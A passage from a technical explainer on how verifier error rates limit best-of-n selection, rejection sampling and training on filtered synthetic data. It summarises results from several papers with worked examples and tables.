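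If accuracy falls as samples are added, the ROC curve must be non-concave somewhere, meaning that over some range of scores, higher-scored answers are less often correct. The drop persists when this range is at the very top. With verifier C, accuracy peaks at about 58% near 22 samples. Further samples mostly replace middle-scored answers, which are right 60% of the time, with top-scored ones, which are right 11% of the time. By 1,000 samples, a single unchecked answer is more likely to be correct than the selected one. With verifier B, top-scored answers are correct at least as often as randomly picked ones, but accuracy still drops by more than half from its peak.

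This decline differs from the one that penalties for false positives cause on a mix of easy and hard tasks. Here accuracy itself falls, and it can fall on a single problem.

A user who knew these figures could fix the verifier by ranking the middle score above the top one, and C's accuracy would then approach 60%. However, learning the figures requires correctness labels for the highest-scored answers, and in this example fewer than one answer in 500 gets the top score.

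Researchers observed declines of this kind before they had the ROC explanation. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to score solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and found that the gains from best-of-n reversed at several hundred samples. Unless the measured drop was noise, the concavity result implies that their verifier had a non-concave ROC curve on at least some problems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied the reversal in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where "overoptimization" means that selecting more strongly for a reward model's score eventually lowers the quality that the score should measure. They used graded quality instead of right and wrong answers, so the concavity result doesn't apply directly to their work.

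*Large Language Monkeys* reports that selection accuracy levelled off but did not fall as the number of samples grew. Between 100 and 10,000 samples per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest improvement from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. The ROC analysis applies only to reward-model selection, because majority voting does not rank single answers by score. A flat average for reward-model selection could mean that every problem had reached its limit, or that gains on some problems offset losses on others.

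### Why small samples do not predict large ones

The first gains from filtering depend on the opposite end of the curve, where the verifier's ability to recognize bad answers matters most. In rejection sampling, raising the threshold slightly rejects only the lowest-scored answers. At first, accuracy rises by p for each additional draw if all of those answers are wrong, and doesn't rise at all if they are right as often as the rest. The ceiling depends instead on how well the verifier ranks the highest-scored answers. A verifier could be good at spotting arithmetic errors and still be unable to tell a sound proof from a polished wrong one.

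Dorner and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. For any verifier whose best-of-n accuracy has a limit below 100%, and any finite range of n, there are other verifiers whose accuracy matches it over that range as closely as one likes. As n grows further, the accuracy of one of these verifiers approaches zero and that of another approaches 100%. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, they stated such a result only for rejection sampling, and they later extended it to best-of-n.

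The construction changes only the highest scores. Suppose the top-scored 0.01% of wrong answers outrank every correct answer. With a base rate of 0.2, this changes accuracy at 100 samples by at most 0.8 percentage points, because a batch of 100 rarely contains such an answer. With enough samples, a batch almost always contains one, so accuracy approaches zero. If instead a small share of correct answers outranks every wrong answer, accuracy approaches 100%.

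If the ROC curve is known to be concave, accuracy can only rise or stay level as the budget grows, which rules out the pessimistic case. Concavity does little to constrain the optimistic case. If rejection sampling's accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tested, it could stop rising there or eventually reach 100%.

This worst-case result doesn't show that extrapolation usually fails, and Dorner and colleagues leave open whether realistic assumptions about ROC curves would permit it. A short extrapolation is also safer than a long one. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) prove that if best-of-n is correct with probability q on a problem, the answers selected from n samples and from any larger number up to 2n differ in correctness with probability at most q(1 − q), so accuracy can change by at most that amount. If best-of-100 is right 95% of the time on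 a problem, best-of-200 must be within 4.75 percentage points of that. If best-of-100 is right half the time, the margin is 25 points. The margin widens with each further doubling.

### Tests on GSM8K and MATH-500

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH-500. The models served as both generators and verifiers. A verifier reasoned step by step about an answer, then scored it from 0 to 10. In most experiments, the verifier did this five times per answer and the researchers averaged the scores.

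The experiments used 1,000 scored answers to each of a small set of problems. ROC curves were estimated from these answers and used in the formulas to predict accuracy, and the predictions were compared with simulated runs of best-of-n and rejection sampling. On GSM8K question 58, Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers and larger Qwen3 models (4B, 14B and 32B) scored them. The verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n accuracy up to three samples. With more samples their accuracies diverged, as predicted from the different slopes of their ROC curves near the origin.

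On another GSM8K question, the researchers compared rejection sampling with best-of-n, using Llama-3.2-3B as the generator and two Llama verifiers that each scored an answer only once. Rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of draws, even though one verifier's ROC curve was not fully concave. Concavity is thus sufficient for the advantage but not necessary. The predictions were off by less than one percentage point.

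The close match mainly confirms that the formulas are right, because the researchers drew the simulated batches from the same 1,000 answers that they used to estimate the curves. It doesn't show whether a curve estimated from one set of answers predicts accuracy on new ones. A sample of 1,000 also contains few answers in the top 0.1% of scores, and those answers could decide the outcome at several thousand draws.

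The scores were also coarse, since an average of five whole numbers from 0 to 10 can take only 51 values, and many answers may tie for the highest. Rejection sampling often stopped after a few draws even at the strictest threshold. To simulate larger sampling budgets, the researchers rejected some top-scored answers at random, which increases the number of draws without improving accuracy. When many answers tie for the top score, accuracy stops improving after a few draws, and its limit is the precision of that score.

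The theory covers one problem at a time, so the researchers also ran both methods on the full test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. They capped rejection sampling at 25 draws and counted a problem as wrong if the verifier accepted none of them. Rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets on both datasets, but best-of-n caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at small budgets but noticeably differently at larger ones, so a developer who tested them with only a few samples would have had no reason to choose the larger verifier.

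### Measuring the curve instead of extrapolating it

If accuracy at a large n can't be inferred from accuracy at a small n, the alternative is to measure it. Sarkar and Baichoo calculate what this requires. They estimate the curve that developers usually publish, which is best-of-n accuracy on a benchmark for every n up to some maximum, rather than the ROC curve.

Sampling 64 answers to each of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, gives a rough but unbiased estimate of the curve at every n up to 64, using 6,400 answers in total. But someone who picks the best-looking n from such a curve may be picking one that scored well by chance. To guard against this, Sarkar and Baichoo require an error band that contains the whole true curve with 95% confidence. A standard method with a sample size fixed in advance needs 192,000 answers to get a band of about three percentage points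 on either side.

Much of this sampling goes toward reducing uncertainty that a benchmark audit can avoid. At 64 samples, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is correct comes from differences between questions. That variance matters when questions are drawn at random, but a benchmark is a fixed list, and an audit can sample every question equally often. Sarkar and Baichoo designed an audit that draws two fresh batches per question in each round and uses the agreement between them to estimate the remaining noise. It certified the MMLU-Pro curve with 79,133 answers. On 185 held-out sets of stored, scored answers, it used 0.74 times as many answers as the most efficient competing certified method for curves up to n = 64, and 0.53 times as many for curves up to n = 1,024.

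An audit must generate some minimum number of answers, and that number grows in proportion to the largest n. Suppose that each draw has a 0.15% chance of producing an answer that outscores all the usual ones and is wrong where they are right. Such answers would shift accuracy at n = 64 by more than six points, and an audit needs on the order of 2,000 answers to rule them out. This is the practical counterpart of the impossibility result, since nobody can exclude a reversal at a given n without generating enough answers to see the rare ones that would cause it.

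The auditor has to check an answer only if it outscores all the earlier ones in its batch, because no other answer is ever the winner as the batch grows. If scores don't tie, a batch of 64 contains fewer than five such answers on average. This helps most where generating answers is cheap and grading them requires an expert.

The audit covers only the average for one model, one verifier and one list of questions, up to the largest n tested. That average can hide reversals on single questions. On MATH-500, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scores from a reward model, Sarkar and Baichoo found that the average rose smoothly with n while accuracy on single questions ranged from 0 to 1. The median curve among their 185 sets came within about three points of its best value by n = 10. For many pairs of model and verifier, the practical question is therefore whether more than ten samples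 are worth the extra compute.

### What average error leaves out

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the performance of best-of-n using a single number, the verifier's mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between its score and the true reward. Such bounds need less information than an entire ROC curve and don't require every answer to be either right or wrong. But an average over ordinary answers contains little information about the highest-scored ones. If the three score levels in the example stand for 1, 0.6 and 0.1, verifier A has a mean squared error of 0.120 and C has 0.121. The bound therefore gives them nearly the same guarantee, although at 1,000 samples A's accuracy is 79% and C's is 19%.

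*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Youden index, J, which is TPR minus FPR at one threshold. The researchers also limit how far the distribution of returned answers may move from the model's own. They measure this by dividing the probability of returning an answer by the model's probability of producing it, then averaging this ratio over the returned answers. They call the limit coverage, a different use of the word from the chance of drawing a correct answer. A sampler that returns only correct answers has an average ratio of 1/p, where p is the base rate, so the ratio is 5 when p is 0.2.

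They measure the loss, meaning the gap between the best accuracy the limit permits and the accuracy a sampler achieves. If the limit is loose enough to permit 100% accuracy, the loss from rejection sampling is

loss = (1 − p) · (1 − p·J/s)

where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a sample. For a threshold at the middle score, J is 0.5 and s is 0.2, so the loss is 40 points and the accuracy is 60%. This agrees with Dorner and colleagues' formula, and the two can be shown to be the same by substituting the definitions of J and s.

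The analyses differ when the limit is tight. Rejection sampling has an average ratio of 1/s, so a strict filter exceeds a tight limit. To stay within it, Mukherjee and colleagues propose a sampler that sometimes returns answers the verifier rejected. As the limit loosens, the loss at first grows, because the best permitted accuracy rises faster than the accuracy of a sampler with a faulty verifier. Once the limit permits 100% accuracy, loosening it further can reduce the loss if the verifier is good enough. Eventually both accuracies stop changing, so the loss stays constant.

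J alone is a poor guide for choosing a threshold. When verifier A accepts only answers with the top score, J drops from 0.5 to 0.007 because the true and false positive rates are both tiny, yet precision rises from 60% to 83%. A filter that discards most correct answers has a low J, but a user who needs only one answer may not care about the discarded ones.

### Training on the score

Developers also use verifier scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs earn more reward. They often add a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model. Dorner and colleagues show that if the reward is 1 when an answer's score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, the best policy under this objective approaches the output of rejection sampling as β approaches zero.

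The optimal policy multiplies the original probability of every accepted answer by e^(1/β), leaves the rejected answers as they were, and rescales the total to 1. With the threshold at the middle score, the original model gives accepted answers a total probability of 20%. At β = 0.5 this rises to 65%, and accuracy is 42%. At β = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%, and accuracy is 60%, which is the precision of the filter. Accepted answers keep their proportions to one another, so the probabilities of wrong and correct accepted answers increase by the same factor.

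Dorner and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the finding by Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuning a model on its own accepted outputs was competitive with reinforcement learning on the same reward. They also suggest that the slope of the ROC curve at the origin may limit what reward training can achieve, just as it limits selection.

That suggestion goes further than the proof, which describes the optimal policy for a single problem, not the model that a training run produces. A penalty that shrinks toward zero also differs from no penalty. At β = 0, every mixture of accepted answers earns the full reward, even one made up entirely of wrong answers. Nothing in the objective then keeps accuracy at the filter's precision, so accuracy could end up above or below it after training.

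## More samples or better checks for the same budget

Samples and checks both use compute, so a user with a fixed budget per problem has to divide it between them. The user can draw as many samples as possible from one model, take some from a second model, or draw fewer samples and check each one several times. Iyengar compared these options using other researchers' published answers, correctness labels and verifier verdicts.

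When checks take a lot of compute, adding more of them sharply reduces the number of samples a budget allows. If a language-model judge's verdict takes as much compute as a sample, as Iyengar assumes, a budget of 100 units allows 50 samples with one check each or 10 samples with nine checks each. Unit tests take almost no compute by comparison, so with tests the main choice is which models to sample from.

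### Small and large budgets

False positives matter little at small budgets but a lot at large ones. Iyengar compares a real verifier with an ideal one that has the same true positive rate (TPR) but never accepts a wrong sample, and proves that the real verifier's success rate is lower by at most n times its false positive rate (FPR), averaged over tasks. Their outcomes can differ only if the real verifier accepts at least one wrong sample, and the probability of that in n draws is at most n · FPR.

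In the earlier problem, the base rate is 0.05, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.02. With five samples, the bound implies that the loss is at most 10 percentage points. The actual loss is only 0.8 points, because a false positive does harm only if the batch also contains an accepted correct sample that it could displace. With 100 samples, the bound is 200 points, more than any possible loss, and the 70% ceiling determines the result.

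| Change | Success with 5 samples | Success with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 70.2% |
| Twice as many samples | 34.0% | 70.3% |
| Half the FPR | 20.2% | 82.3% |
| No false positives | 20.6% | 99.0% |

At five samples, doubling the number of samples adds 14 points, while removing every false positive adds less than one point. At 100 samples, doubling the number adds almost nothing, while halving the false positive rate adds 12 points.

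Iyengar also shows that if every task has an FPR of at least f and a TPR no lower than f, the distance to the ceiling shrinks at least as fast as (1 − f)^n. A verifier with more false positives therefore has a lower ceiling and can reach it sooner. Fast convergence is not guaranteed when some tasks have an FPR near zero. The example tests in CodeContests have an FPR of zero on most problems and a high FPR on a few, so success can keep rising on most problems long after it has levelled off on the others.

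### When repeated checks help

Checking an answer again helps only if the verifier's errors are at least partly independent from one check to the next. Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own probability, q, that a single check accepts it. The errors are entirely independent if q is the same for every wrong answer, and they repeat on every check if q is always 0 or 1.

Between these extremes, voting pushes each answer's chance of acceptance toward 0 if q is below one half and toward 1 if q is above it. A wrong answer that convinces most checks therefore becomes more likely to pass. Write T_k and F_k for the TPR and FPR of a majority vote over k checks. By Bayes' rule, voting lowers precision, and with it the ceiling, exactly when

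F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

In an example from the paper, 60% of the wrong answers are convincing, and a single check accepts each of them with probability q = 0.75. For the other 40%, q is 0.05. One check therefore accepts 0.6 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 47% of wrong answers. With very many checks, all the convincing ones pass and all the others fail, so the false positive rate (FPR) rises to 60%.

The effect of voting on precision depends on how often each correct answer passes a check. In case A, nine out of ten correct answers always pass and the tenth never does, so voting leaves the TPR at 90%. In case B, every correct answer has a 0.6 probability of passing each check, so voting raises the TPR toward 100%. The base rate is 0.4 in both cases.

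| Checks per answer | FPR | TPR, case A | Precision, case A | TPR, case B | Precision, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 90% | 56.1% | 60% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 51% | 90% | 54.1% | 65% | 45.9% |
| 9 | 57% | 90% | 51.3% | 73% | 46.1% |
| Limit | 60% | 90% | 50.0% | 100% | 52.6% |

In case A, voting multiplies the acceptance rate for wrong answers by up to 1.28 and leaves the rate for correct answers unchanged, so precision falls. In case B, voting eventually multiplies the acceptance rate for correct answers by 1.67, and precision rises even though the FPR also rises. But most of that gain comes after the ninth check, and few users have the budget for that many.

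Iyengar tested the condition on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with each check assigned at random to one of eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, replacing a single check with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a relative increase of about 5%. The rate for correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a relative increase of under 3%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so many of the errors were fixed and shared between judges. Voting lowered the ceiling for 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling stayed at about 72%. Success at a given number of samples changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the eight extra checks were wasted.

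On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. Success rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples per question, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64, which fits the pattern that better checks matter more at larger budgets. Because the checks came from eight different judges, these results don't show what happens when one judge gives nine verdicts. A single judge would probably repeat its mistakes more often.

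Average error rates predict such gains poorly. When Iyengar put the judges' average rates into the formula, the formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points on GPQA with 64 samples, about twice the real gain. The judges' TPR and FPR both varied with question difficulty, which averaging hides. A forecast that used each question's answers and verdicts predicted a gain of 4.6 points.

### Samples from a second model

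A second model can help even if it is weaker overall, provided it does better on the problems where the first one fails. Suppose model A solves half of the problems with probability 0.5 per sample and the other half with probability 0.02. Model B's probabilities on the same two halves are 0.2 and 0.1. Ten samples from A give 59% coverage, while five from each model give 73%.

Different models tend to fail on the same problems. On 128 MATH problems, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, and there were 38 problems that both models solved less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two models would have added about 5 points if their failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6. Iyengar also found 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved.

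Changing the generator also changes the verifier's error rates. Using the HumanEval data that Stroebl and colleagues released, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues had found that weaker models have lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of their accepted programs is correct. Both results can hold because precision also depends on how often the model is right. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, 88% of its accepted programs are correct.

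If a verifier returns a score, setting a new threshold for each generator can correct the change in how often it accepts wrong answers. With one fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct more often than wrong answers from the 8B version. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the 70B version's wrong answers more often.

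### Choosing from a small labelled pilot

Since the best division depends on the models, the verifier and the budget, Iyengar proposes using a pilot to choose it. The method, SPLIT, typically uses 32 labelled samples per task on half of a benchmark's tasks. It estimates how difficulty and verifier errors vary, predicts the success of each option within the budget, and picks the one with the highest predicted success. The table shows how far SPLIT's choice fell short of the best option on the other half of the tasks.

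| Decision | Data | Loss with SPLIT | Loss with fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and number of samples | MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 points | Strongest model only: 12.35 |
| Models and number of samples | CodeContests, example tests | 0.62 | Strongest model only: 0.94; equal mix: 2.33 |
| Checks per answer | MATH-500, judges | 0.06 | Always one: 0.10; always nine: 1.69 |
| Checks per answer | GPQA, judges | 0.02 | Always one: 2.58; always nine: 3.84 |
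| Acceptance threshold | SWE-bench Verified, language-model verifier | 0.33 | Always 0.5: 2.62; no verifier: 3.58 |

The largest difference is partly an artifact of the comparison. The "strongest model only" rule did badly on MATH because a single sample from Llama-3-70B exceeded the smallest budgets, so the rule returned nothing. With real tests on CodeContests, the rule's disadvantage could be due to chance. The SWE-bench figure comes from a version of SPLIT that lets error rates differ between tasks, and a version with one average TPR for all tasks lost 2.36 points. SPLIT also needs a pilot with correctness labels, and the pilot's tasks and models must resemble those in later use.

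In the SWE-bench case, the best way to use a verifier changed with the number of samples. With one sample, accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of resolved tasks from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no other patch to use when the verifier rejected a correct one. SPLIT used no verifier for one sample, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

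A user can also save compute by no longer sampling once the verifier accepts an answer, as in rejection sampling. In simulations on CodeContests, this cut compute by 5 to 25%. Using the saved compute on problems that still had no accepted answer raised the success rate by about half a percentage point.

### Better verifiers at the same number of samples

A user can also switch to a verifier language model that is less similar to the generator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, with each model checking its own answers, those of its own family and those of other families. They measured the gain from filtering as precision minus the base rate. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions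 were more similar to the generator's.

This experiment changed the verifier's error rates, not the number of samples, but similarity between solver and verifier may not be the only cause of the small gains. The possible gain also depends on how often the solver is already right. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from any filter, while one that is right 30% of the time can gain up to 70. A strong model that checks itself therefore has little room to gain, whatever its biases. The false positive rate (FPR) is not limited in this way, and it was also higher when strong models checked themselves, but their wrong answers may also be harder for any verifier to spot. Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate check may also have repeated work some models had already done, since Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions,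 compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Finer scores can help without any new samples. A judge that gives whole-number scores often rates two answers the same, which happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead averages 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. In pairs of one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, the share in which the successful attempt scored higher rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations raised this share from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one of them alone.

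All three changes lowered the verifier's error rate on a fixed set of attempts. But sixteen evaluations removed only about a tenth of the errors, which suggests that most errors recur when the verifier evaluates the same attempt again. The practical effect is also modest at small n. If half of the attempts are correct, raising pairwise accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5% raises best-of-2 accuracy from about 62% to 64%. Pairwise accuracy, like the area under the ROC curve, is little help in predicting best-of-n accuracy at large n.

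Comparing attempts in pairs also takes compute, since 20 attempts form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by comparing each attempt with two others, then comparing every attempt with the few that did best. If they use the best three, 20 attempts need 74 comparisons.

A verifier can also use the other answers in the batch to score each one. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small verifier that scores each answer using the generator's internal representations of all the answers in the batch. On mathematics problems, it improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong baselines with the same number of samples, so the gain came from better scores. The verifier takes 0.006 seconds for 16 answers because it makes only one pass through a single network layer. A language model that reads the 16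 answers and picks one takes about 130 seconds.

### Cheaper verifiers and more samples

A weaker verifier can be the better choice if it uses little enough compute. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares a generative verifier, Heimdall, which writes a critique before its verdict, with a discriminative one, which returns a score in a single pass. The generator had 32 billion parameters and the discriminative verifier had 1.5 billion. For 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, discriminative scoring added 2% to the compute used to generate them, while one Heimdall critique per solution added more than 150%.

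Best-of-32 with the discriminative verifier alone reached 60.8% on AIME 2025, while taking the most common final answer reached 66.6%. Methods that combine the verifier's scores with the vote reached about 69%, probably because when a wrong answer gets one very high score, usually few other solutions reach the same answer. These methods need answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so they don't transfer directly to programs.

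At equal total compute, the combined methods beat Heimdall by 6.1 points at a budget of 5 × 10^15 operations and by 2.5 points at 10^16. The smaller budget covers about eight solutions with discriminative scores, but only about three if Heimdall checks each one once. The discriminative verifier therefore helped mainly by leaving more compute for samples. Its advantage ended at about 2.2 × 10^16 operations, enough for roughly 34 solutions with discriminative scores. Beyond that point, extra solutions added little, and checking each solution twice with the more accurate Heimdall gave better results. This matches the two regimes in Iyengar's analysis, although the selection rule is different.

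### Verifiers of graded strength

Few experiments vary the FPR while holding everything else fixed. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) varied it on 28 LiveCodeBench programming problems that Qwen3-8B solved in some, but fewer than 70%, of its attempts. For each problem, they sampled 512 programs and built three verifiers from small sets of tests, chosen to reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs. A fourth verifier accepted everything. They kept a newly generated test only if all the correct programs gave the same output on it, which limits false negatives. Because the tests are repeatable, rerunning them on the same program repeats any error.

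Drawing more samples improved rejection sampling mainly when the verifier was strong, because a weak verifier keeps the ceiling on success low. On a problem with a base rate of 0.2, verifiers that accept every correct program and reject 25%, 50% or 75% of the wrong ones have ceilings of 25%, 33% and 50%. Eight samples bring success within one point of each ceiling, so drawing more can add at most one point.

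Yoshiyama and colleagues used the extra compute to change the generator instead. Their method has one copy of the model write practice problems related to the target problem, while another copy trains on solving them. The training never uses the target problem's verifier, so it changes neither the tests nor the number of final answers, only the base rate. With no verifier at all, the share of correct answers rose by 35 points. (The researchers calibrated the graded tests on programs from the untrained model, so the trained model's wrong programs may pass at different rates.)

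The method takes a lot of compute. A full run for one target problem uses 19,200 attempts at practice problems, though most of the improvement came in the first fifth of training. The method also needs a model that can already solve the problem occasionally. On the nine problems with a base rate of 10% or less, it gained almost nothing, and with the strongest verifiers it did slightly worse than sampling from the untrained model.

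## Training once on filtered synthetic data

When a developer trains a model on accepted answers, the new model's accuracy can be higher or lower than the precision of its training data. Training fits general patterns to many examples, so the effect of wrong examples depends on how many there are and whether they share a pattern.

Suppose a developer trains a model to label product reviews as positive or negative, using a filtered set in which 90% of the labels are right. If the errors are random, most labels in any large group of similar reviews are right, and a model that learns the majority label is almost always right. Suppose instead that the errors are all on sarcastic reviews, which make up 10% of the set. The model then learns to misread sarcasm, and its accuracy stays at 90% however many reviews the developer adds.

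### The threshold for learning the right labels

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) calculated how accurate a verifier must be for a single round of training on filtered synthetic data to succeed. "Model collapse" is the loss of quality that can occur when models train on other models' output. In their theoretical setting, each input is a point in a high-dimensional space and belongs to one of two equally common classes, each forming a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. A generator labels the points, a verifier accepts or rejects each labelled point, and a new linear classifier trains only on the accepted ones.

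The paper writes φ for the verifier's true positive rate (TPR) and ψ for its false positive rate (FPR), and combines them into one number:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ) = TPR / (TPR + FPR)

A verifier that accepts everything has a p* of 0.5, and one that never accepts a wrong label has a p* of 1. Despite the similar symbols, p* sets a limit on the generator's error rate, 1 − p, where p is the base rate. As the number of training examples grows without limit, the new model's accuracy approaches 100% if 1 − p is below p*, and 0% if 1 − p is above it. (Accuracy here means agreement with the best possible classifier, since the two clouds overlap.)

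The proof assumes that any two points in the same class are about equally similar. Examples with the same true class and the same label then have equal influence on the classifier. Correct and wrong labels push it in opposite directions, so the outcome depends on which are more numerous among the accepted examples. The new model learns the right labels if

TPR · p > FPR · (1 − p)

This means that precision exceeds 50%. Filtering raises precision whenever TPR exceeds FPR, but neither condition implies the other. The table gives three invented cases. As a simple illustration of learning from limited data, it also shows the chance that most labels are correct in a group of 11 or 101 similar accepted examples.

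| Base rate | TPR | FPR | p* | Precision | Correct majority among 11 | Correct majority among 101 | Accuracy with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 44% | 35% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 57% | 69% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 71% | 94% | over 99.9% | 100% |

In the first case, filtering raises precision from 40% to 44%, but the new model still learns the reverse of the true labels. In the second case, a lower FPR raises precision above 50%, and the new model learns the true labels. In the third case, filtering lowers precision from 80% to 71%, but the new model still learns the true labels.

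The theorem also assumes that the verifier judges each example independently and, in the theorem's simple form, that the verifier's error rates are the same for both classes. The most restrictive assumption is that all points within a class are equally similar to each other. This rules out a recognizable subgroup, such as the sarcastic reviews, in which the errors could concentrate.

Later theory has confirmed the threshold but not the sudden jump. In *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024) let the number of dimensions grow in proportion to the number of examples, so data stay limited relative to the size of the problem. They found the same critical error rate, 73% for a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3. At that rate the new model does no better than guessing, and its accuracy changes gradually on either side. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025)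 derives conditions under which training on unfiltered data diverges while training on filtered data remains stable.

El Firdoussi and colleagues trained the language model Falcon 2-11B to prefer safe responses and tested how verification affected the results. They combined 5,000 human-labelled comparisons with up to 35,000 synthetic ones, and swapped the safe and less safe responses in 10% or 50% of the synthetic comparisons. With a verifier that had a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the model's safety improved steadily as they added synthetic data. When the verifier instead accepted a random half of the comparisons, performance dropped, and it improved only with very large amounts of synthetic data.

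### Random noise and shared mistakes

The limit of one half predates language models. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) proved that a yes-or-no rule can be learned when each label has the same independent probability η of being wrong, for any η below one half. In a filtered dataset, η corresponds to one minus precision.

Consider a candidate rule that is wrong on a share d of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, which happens with probability

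d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share η of the labels. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, so a learner can find a good rule by choosing the one with the fewest disagreements. The required number of examples grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². With a million candidate rules, about 5,500 examples at 90% precision are enough to find a rule with an error rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence. At 57% precision, the corresponding number is about 172,000. (These figures ignore computing time, and Angluin and Laird also showed that the search for the best rule is intractable in general.)

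The guarantee fails when the errors share a pattern, because a wrong rule can then fit the labels better than the true one. In the sarcasm example, a rule that misreads sarcasm agrees with every label, whereas the true rule disagrees with 10% of them (η = 0.1). A learner that minimizes disagreements will therefore choose the wrong rule. In the worst case, an adversary chooses the corrupted examples. Angluin and Laird cite a 1987 result by Kearns and Li that in this case no learner can reliably achieve an error rate at or below the share of corrupted examples. Reaching 95% accuracy would require fewer than 5% of the examples to be corrupted, whereas a learner can tolerate any rate of random noise below 50%.

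The mistakes that get past a verifier are unlikely to be random. For example, if a test suite has no test with an empty list, crashes on empty lists make up a larger share of the errors after filtering than before. Filtering can then raise precision without improving the trained model. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled reviews. All 100 sarcastic reviews are labelled wrongly, and 270 of the other 900 have random label errors. A verifier that removes only the random errors raises precision from 63% to 86%. With enough data, a model that learns the majority label for each kind of review reaches 90% accuracy with or without the filtering.

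Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds of error by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so precision was exactly 50%. In one dataset the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. The largest model in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on consistent ones.

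Part of this gap arises because random errors are spread over many wrong answers, so the correct answer can be the most likely single one even if its probability is well below one half. For problems like these, precision does not strictly have to reach 50%. To separate this effect from a real preference for correct answers, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. The correct solution's share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with consistent ones. A share of 50% would mean that the model merely reproduced the proportions in its data.

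When the consistent errors outnumbered the correct solutions by 60 to 40, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. These results agree with the theory, although the experiment involved no verifier and the models were very small. A separate experiment produced an exception, in which models preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of comparisons even though the errors followed one consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication. Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements, and has withdrawn an earlier claim that models resist false rules more strongly when the rules take longer to describe.

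### Eigenvalues and news summaries

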